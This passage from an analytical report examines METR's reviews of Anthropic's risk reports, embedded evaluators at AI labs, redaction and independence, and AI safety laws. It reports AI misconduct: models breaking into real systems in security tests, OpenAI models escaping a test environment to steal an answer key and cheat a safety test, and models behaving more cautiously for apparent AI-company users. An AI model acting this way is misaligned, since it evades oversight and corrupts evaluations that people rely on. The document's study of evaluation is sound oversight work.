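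METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace a researcher, when AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose what to study. Sixteen accurate answers about replacing an entry-level researcher would therefore not rule out a dramatic speedup.

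### How much sixteen answers can show

Suppose that Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a large technical staff, and that a share p of the whole staff would have said yes. The chance that all 16 would say no is (1 − p)^16. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For n people who all say no, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 16 people this gives 1 − 0.829, or about 17 per cent. Even if all 16 had said no without prompting, one in six employees might still have thought the model met the threshold.

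| People asked, all saying no | Highest plausible share of yes answers among all staff |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Leaving out the missing answer barely changes the result, but the follow-ups had a large effect. If the five original answers counted as yes, the share in the sample would be 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 11 to 59 per cent for the whole staff. The result therefore depended much more on what the five respondents had meant than on the size of the sample.

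The formula also assumes a random sample of people who answered independently. Anthropic deliberately mixed researchers with people who maintain its systems, which probably made the group more representative but did not make it random. The answers may not have been independent either, because the 16 worked for the same company and may have seen the same internal results or discussed the model with one another. Goldman's calculation showed that a second opinion adds little if it merely follows the first. If the 16 answers carried only as much information as five independent ones, the upper bound would be 45 per cent.

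The 17 per cent is an upper limit on the share of employees who might have held an opinion, not the chance that the model was dangerous. A larger survey would not help establish whether the model was dangerous if most employees were mistaken about it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do this kind of research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished material that supported the conclusion, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the risk report alone. Much of the better evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

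METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the missing answer and to clarify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. METR published a second version of its review that accounted for both corrections.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then Claude was writing most of the new code in Anthropic's products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also had an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than its top model, Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low".

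This time the main question was how fast the models were improving. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also said it was less confident than before that it had not crossed the threshold, because its best tests no longer showed improvements.

METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative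 to describe this as about 2 than as less than 2.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is only about 11 days of progress at the old rate, far too little to measure. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. As with the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, the public version gave readers a firmer impression than the fuller document supported.

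In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It also found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed what METR called the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger, so a company that crosses the threshold may need to start on stronger precautions at once even if its models are still safe.

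### Changes to the threshold

The threshold changed between the two reports. The February survey had asked about entry-level researchers because a 2025 version of the policy had a threshold for models that could automate their work. In the version adopted in February 2026, the threshold was automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large teams of top researchers. In April Anthropic revised how it would decide whether that had happened, and called the revisions mostly clarifications with some substantive changes.

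On 8 July, a week before the date METR's review considered, Anthropic changed the definition again. Staff had asked whether it would count if AI made research much faster but overall progress did not speed up because other sources of progress were declining. The company decided that it would not. The actual rate of progress now has to be double both the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

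| What is happening | Expected rate without AI | Actual rate | Double both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up otherwise steady progress | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Extra computing power does much of the work | 1.5 | 2 | No |

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch when AI's improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and admitted that this had been hard to define. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, progress may continue at its usual pace. That is a sensible reason for the change, and the company published it, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross when the company was close to it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two executives then decide whether the company has crossed the revised threshold.

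The July change does not explain why METR and Anthropic disagreed. For its estimate, METR compared Anthropic's actual rate of progress with the company's past rate, so the estimate excluded progress that only made up for a slowdown.

The Next Web noted that Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August the company said its models did not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that they did not meet the old one, because the company acknowledged that they might give people trying to make these weapons significant help.

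### METR's own estimate

On the same day as its November review, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October, METR staff examined the company's data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

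Anthropic's main measure was its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The company compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
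| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how the test questions vary in difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much is unknown.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index might have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies might do more than Anthropic to tune their models for tests, and adding those models would then distort the comparison. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the acceleration.

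Adding the scores of newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. He observes that someone could argue for that possibility from public models alone. Outsiders who could follow only public releases would have lacked some of the strongest evidence.

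Overall, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that persuaded them because Anthropic removed it as confidential. The team also warned that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier real-world work.

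The threshold also depends on why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It thought that other factors, which might include hiring, had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could be true even though progress has only doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and wrote in a personal capacity.

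Cotra's argument also applies to Anthropic's example of an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples each year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 / 3), which is three years of the old progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power contribute equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's own range was 4 to 9 times, which she raised to around 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure depends on a very simple model, and METR treated the polls as weak evidence, so the rough match between 10 and 12 proves little. The model does show that a company can far more than double its researchers' productivity before it doubles its progress.

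### Measurement, judgment and wording

Each of the three main claims combined a measurement with a judgment and a choice of words.

| Claim | Measurement | Judgment | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: no participant thought the model met the threshold | 16 employees' answers, five of which were not "unlikely" at first | The five had misunderstood or changed their minds, and the missing answer meant no | "None" |
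| August: not yet a factor of 2 | An indicator that implied 1.97 | The true figure was probably a little lower, but might be above 2 | "Not yet" |
| November: about twice as fast | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Interviews and confidential data supported a figure near 2 | "Around twice" |

METR also rounded its figure. Its main estimate of 1.9 is slightly lower than the 1.97 it had calculated from Anthropic's report, and it would be accurate to call either number less than 2 or about 2. METR's wording was more informative because it included a range, so readers could see that the data were not enough to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

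Anthropic chose 2 as the threshold to mark when the benefits of stronger precautions outweigh their drawbacks, though nothing special happens to AI research at exactly that number. The choice is a value judgment of the kind Douglas described, so a better measurement would not determine where the threshold should be. Someone more worried about a missed warning could choose 1.5, and on METR's main estimate Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold.

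Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa quotes. He accepted that removing evidence had made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

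That same week, Anthropic told potential investors in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. If Anthropic had decided in August that it had met the threshold, and had also judged that the published report left out important evidence, its policy would have required an outside review of the entire report. Instead, METR reviewed the section on automated research under an agreement with Anthropic. The public learned of the 1.97 figure because Anthropic chose to let METR see the private version.

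## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic gave METR increasing access over the year before METR compared the private and public versions of the company's August 2026 report. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's reports in October 2025, working from outside the company. A year later, six METR staff had workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools at Anthropic. METR had become an embedded evaluator, which is an outside evaluator whose staff work with access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026.

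### From outside reviewer to embedded evaluator

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, for example by tampering with safety research or with the training data of later models. Anthropic gave METR the full risk report, a critique of it by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

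METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant. METR removed some of the others because Anthropic had revised its report.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had redacted from the report before publication. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and reasonable. Readers therefore had an assessment from an outsider who had read the missing passages. The reviewers acknowledged, however, that their methods would not work against a company that tried to manipulate the review.

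In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. That spring, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its systems, according to a progress report by METR (2026).

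The reviews varied in what they examined. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished material. But when METR criticised the company's survey of 16 employees in May, it did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to withhold evidence.

A company can discover its own mistakes while preparing evidence for an outside evaluator. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

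### The misalignment review of October 2026

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, in its August report, raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from very low to low. METR published its view of that estimate on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report because they had begun before the company offered wider access. Anthropic could have removed any passage from the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. METR made changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

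Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July had been low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

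METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters as much as the agreement, and a reader who saw only the agreement would miss it. Good safeguards might also protect people from next year's model, but reassurance based on a model's limits no longer holds once the company builds a more capable one.

Relying on one document also limited what METR could check. If a company writes that its model behaved well in 98 of 100 tests, a reviewer with only the report can ask whether 100 tests are enough but cannot find out whether the company ran another 50 and left them out.

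Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Goldman's calculation for combining testimony shows how much this matters. In an invented example, a light review finds the risk low in 90 per cent of cases where it is low and in 60 per cent of cases where it is high. A favourable review is then only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. A reader who began with even odds should move to 60 per cent confidence that the risk is low. If better access cut the 60 per cent rate for high-risk cases to 20 per cent, the ratio would be 4.5, and the reader should move to about 82 per cent.

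### What the evaluators may see and whom they may ask

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators to check that it was keeping its promises, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic, which had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced its terms on 15 October. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November.

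| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR staff; the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators | Staff of four AI safety and research organisations |
| Which staff they may question | Employees, directly | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask to speak to others |
| Which systems they see | For METR, nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk staff | Some internal models and training processes, but not the internal messaging system |

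Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read employees' Slack messages to one another. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that if an employee not on the approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

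That rule could silence the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. The nurse manager at Bristol spoke up only to the visiting specialists, and she might have said nothing if the specialists had first had to tell the hospital's managers that she wanted to talk. Von Arx made the related point that interviews help evaluators learn things they had not thought to ask about.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a procedure to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. A company has reasons for some control, since an employee may misdescribe a project or reveal a secret unrelated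 to safety. But it could catch both by checking a draft afterwards, without knowing who had spoken to the assessors.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the team that built the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

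Six people, each reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 670 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in its investigation. Anthropic first flagged 9.2 million of them and then used Claude to examine those. Embedded evaluators will have to use similar tools, and if they use the company's own model, they will be relying partly on what they are evaluating.

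The models may also respond differently to evaluators than to other people. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account might still see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

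### Who pays and who controls publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models for research.

Accenture does not fit that standard as easily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), and has said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology.

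Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not make a review worthless. But those auditors follow published standards and can lose their licences. AI evaluators do not yet have standards or licences, so it matters more who pays them.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded staff publish. It can still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei said it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

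METR's two reviews that autumn show how differently these powers can work in practice.

| | Misalignment review, October | Assessment of research speed, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | One internal report | A private report, extensive internal data and interviews with about 15 employees |
| Could Anthropic redact? | Yes | Yes, any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

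Greater access can make an evaluator better informed but its published reasoning harder to check, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more that a company will want to remove. The review based on far better access was published without most of its best evidence, while the one that Anthropic could have suppressed appeared uncut.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing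 it, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than in most of the earlier disputes. NICE could show Eisai its model under a confidentiality agreement without affecting how well the dementia drugs worked. Details of how Anthropic trains its models might help a competitor build more powerful ones sooner, and faster AI research is one of the dangers METR was assessing. Anthropic also says that some of its safety information could help malicious users. In its first review, METR had agreed that Anthropic's redactions fell into legitimate categories of this kind.

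However, the details that would speed up a dangerous race are often ones that Anthropic would want to keep from competitors, so an outsider cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thought that a company which reserved the right to redact in its first proposal had already failed on safety. That seems too strong, since companies would probably show very little to evaluators who had to publish everything.

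Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), again writing for herself and not for METR, had argued against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thought it was too early to say evaluators were "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove and nobody had settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She proposed that outside investigators instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

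Cotra expected three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less than companies' employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, so a company can safely choose the friendly evaluator.

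She conceded that complete openness is impossible. When METR investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, it published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used. She still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment were much less able to judge it for themselves, because its conclusion depended heavily on how METR's staff had weighed ambiguous evidence that readers could not see.

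A company could protect its secrets and still give readers more information. METR could rate each important redaction, as it did in 2025. Anthropic could release the details after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. It could also show the same confidential evidence to a second evaluator with different funders, who would reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues at METR.

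### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not. The first objection drew on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

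Gyges also questioned METR's funding. METR accepts free use of models, which may be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding also included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had meant the money for METR but admitted having no proof.

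Embedding evaluators in a company could bring them even closer to its employees. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", the process Kwak had described among financial regulators.

METR's published record is evidence against the harshest version of this charge. In 2026 it wrote that one Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it said it had not crossed. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. METR also agreed in all these reviews that the risk was low, and it may well have been right each time. But nobody has seen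 what METR or Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high and a profitable model had to be delayed.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei wrote that embedding evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. The comparison holds for where the evaluators work, and the experience of JPMorgan's examiners in 2012 is a test of whether it holds in other respects.

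| | Federal examiners at JPMorgan | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number on site | About 65 | Six |
| Right to see records | The law | Anthropic's agreement |
| Can the company send them away? | No | Yes |
| What they can do about a problem | Order changes and seek penalties | Publish |
| What the public usually learns | Little, because examination findings are confidential | A review, after redactions |

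Gyges objected most strongly to METR's closeness to Anthropic, but METR's lack of authority seems the larger difference. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, as Gyges also pointed out, and METR cannot make Anthropic delay a model or fix a fault. If Anthropic expelled METR, journalists and investors would ask why, but a company under enough commercial pressure might accept that scrutiny.

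Gyges overstated the power of bank supervisors by writing that regulators will send bankers to prison. That requires prosecutors, who dropped their case against JPMorgan's traders. The examiners had legal authority but still accepted the bank's explanations. They also had no figures of their own, whereas METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR publishes its disagreements, while the New York Fed at first kept Beim's report confidential.

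Amodei has described Anthropic's general strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows what is possible and so raises the standard for the others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his defence of it. OpenAI announced an embedded evaluation programme within weeks of Anthropic's, which gives the idea some support. But OpenAI could also decide how much narrower than Anthropic's to make its programme, whereas a bank cannot choose which of its employees an examiner may speak to.

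### Deference to a second group of experts

An embedded evaluator helps the legislator who doubted a company's safety claim, because she can now hear from a second expert who has seen much of the same evidence and does not earn money from the model's release. When METR objects to something, she also learns what to question the company about.

How much she must still take on trust depends on what the evaluator can publish. METR's criticism of the survey of 16 employees required almost no trust, because anyone can see that a missing answer should not count as a no. Its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast required a great deal, because most of the evidence that persuaded METR is secret. To accept that finding, she has to trust METR's reading of the evidence instead of Anthropic's. That is worth doing because METR has less reason to be biased, but she is still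 relying on its independence and record.

Neither a company's specialists nor its outside evaluators can decide for a legislator how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and METR both called the risk of catastrophe "low", but specialists can agree on that word without asking whether the public would accept the same risk. An evaluator could help by publishing the range of probabilities it means by "low", even when it has to keep the supporting evidence secret. The legislator could then compare that range with the risks the law allows from reactors or medicines, and ask the company why its models should be treated differently.

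## Laws and agreements that make AI companies explain safety decisions

METR could question Anthropic's employees only because the company agreed. Laws in California and the European Union now require AI companies to write down how they judge catastrophic risks, and New York's will from January 2027. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. These laws and agreements differ in what reasoning a company must write down, who may read it, who may contest it, and what happens if it is wrong.

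### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models, which the law defines as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a framework explaining how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it will apply and how it uses outside assessors. When a company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

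A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then follow them. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Companies send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so officials may learn of a danger well before the public does.

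A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But it has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for the redaction allows, so it could argue that even the explanation would reveal a secret. The law also doesn't require anyone to check the redacted version against the full one. METR did this for Anthropic in 2025. The full version would be most useful in a later investigation.

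Only the state's attorney general can take a company to court for breaking these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Late changes to the bill cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law also omits an earlier draft's requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. A committee of the California State Assembly explained that this date was chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

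In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI anyway. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) described an intrusion lasting several days, in which the models tried to steal an answer key so that they could cheat on a safety test.

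That August, OpenAI, which had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that only days remained in the legislative session. A critic named Kimura told Fortune (2026) that extra staff, monitoring and committees would cost small developers the most and create a "moat" around companies such as OpenAI. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by using a revenue threshold to give smaller frontier developers fewer duties, but a new company could still face all of them as it grows.

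### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and write further rules, so the state could have officials who work on these documents full time.

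The European Union's AI Act requires more of companies, but mostly in private. Since August 2025 it has required them to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. When the code came out in 2025, most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

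A company that signs that chapter must send the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, how it decided to go ahead, and what foreseeable conditions would make its argument no longer hold. The last requirement would be useful in a case like METR's misalignment review, where the reassurance depended on what the models could not yet do.

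The AI Office receives these documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary. Companies must publish one only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The public may therefore learn less in Europe than in California about how a company reached its decision, although European officials can check the company's redactions.

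The AI Office can also demand further documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a danger, and businesses that build products on a model can complain to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

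### The White House accord and the federal bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

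Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers obliges a company to publish what its auditor finds. It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

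- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date it will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying, in the words of a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

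The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Journalists and Congress can still use the dates to question companies in January.

The task force's leaders have told companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group is building a system for companies to report breaches, and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. But it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October.

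The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further than the accord. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), this bipartisan House bill would require leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work, and OpenAI supports it. A company could then no longer send its evaluators away, as Anthropic can now. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a chance for a national law in early 2027. A federal law might override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

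| | What a company must write down | Who may read it | Who may contest it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public, after redactions; state officials for internal use | The attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | The public, after redactions; a new state office | The attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
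| EU AI Act and code (in force) | A framework and a full argument for each model | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of turnover; limits on the model |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal standards and reports to the board | The company's board | The auditor and the board committee | No legal penalty |

Anyone may criticise a published framework, but none of the four laws and agreements gives an outside critic the right to a ruling. Eisai was able to take NICE to court over the dementia drugs model, whereas a group that thinks an AI company has broken its own framework has to persuade an official to act.

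### The complaint about OpenAI's coding model

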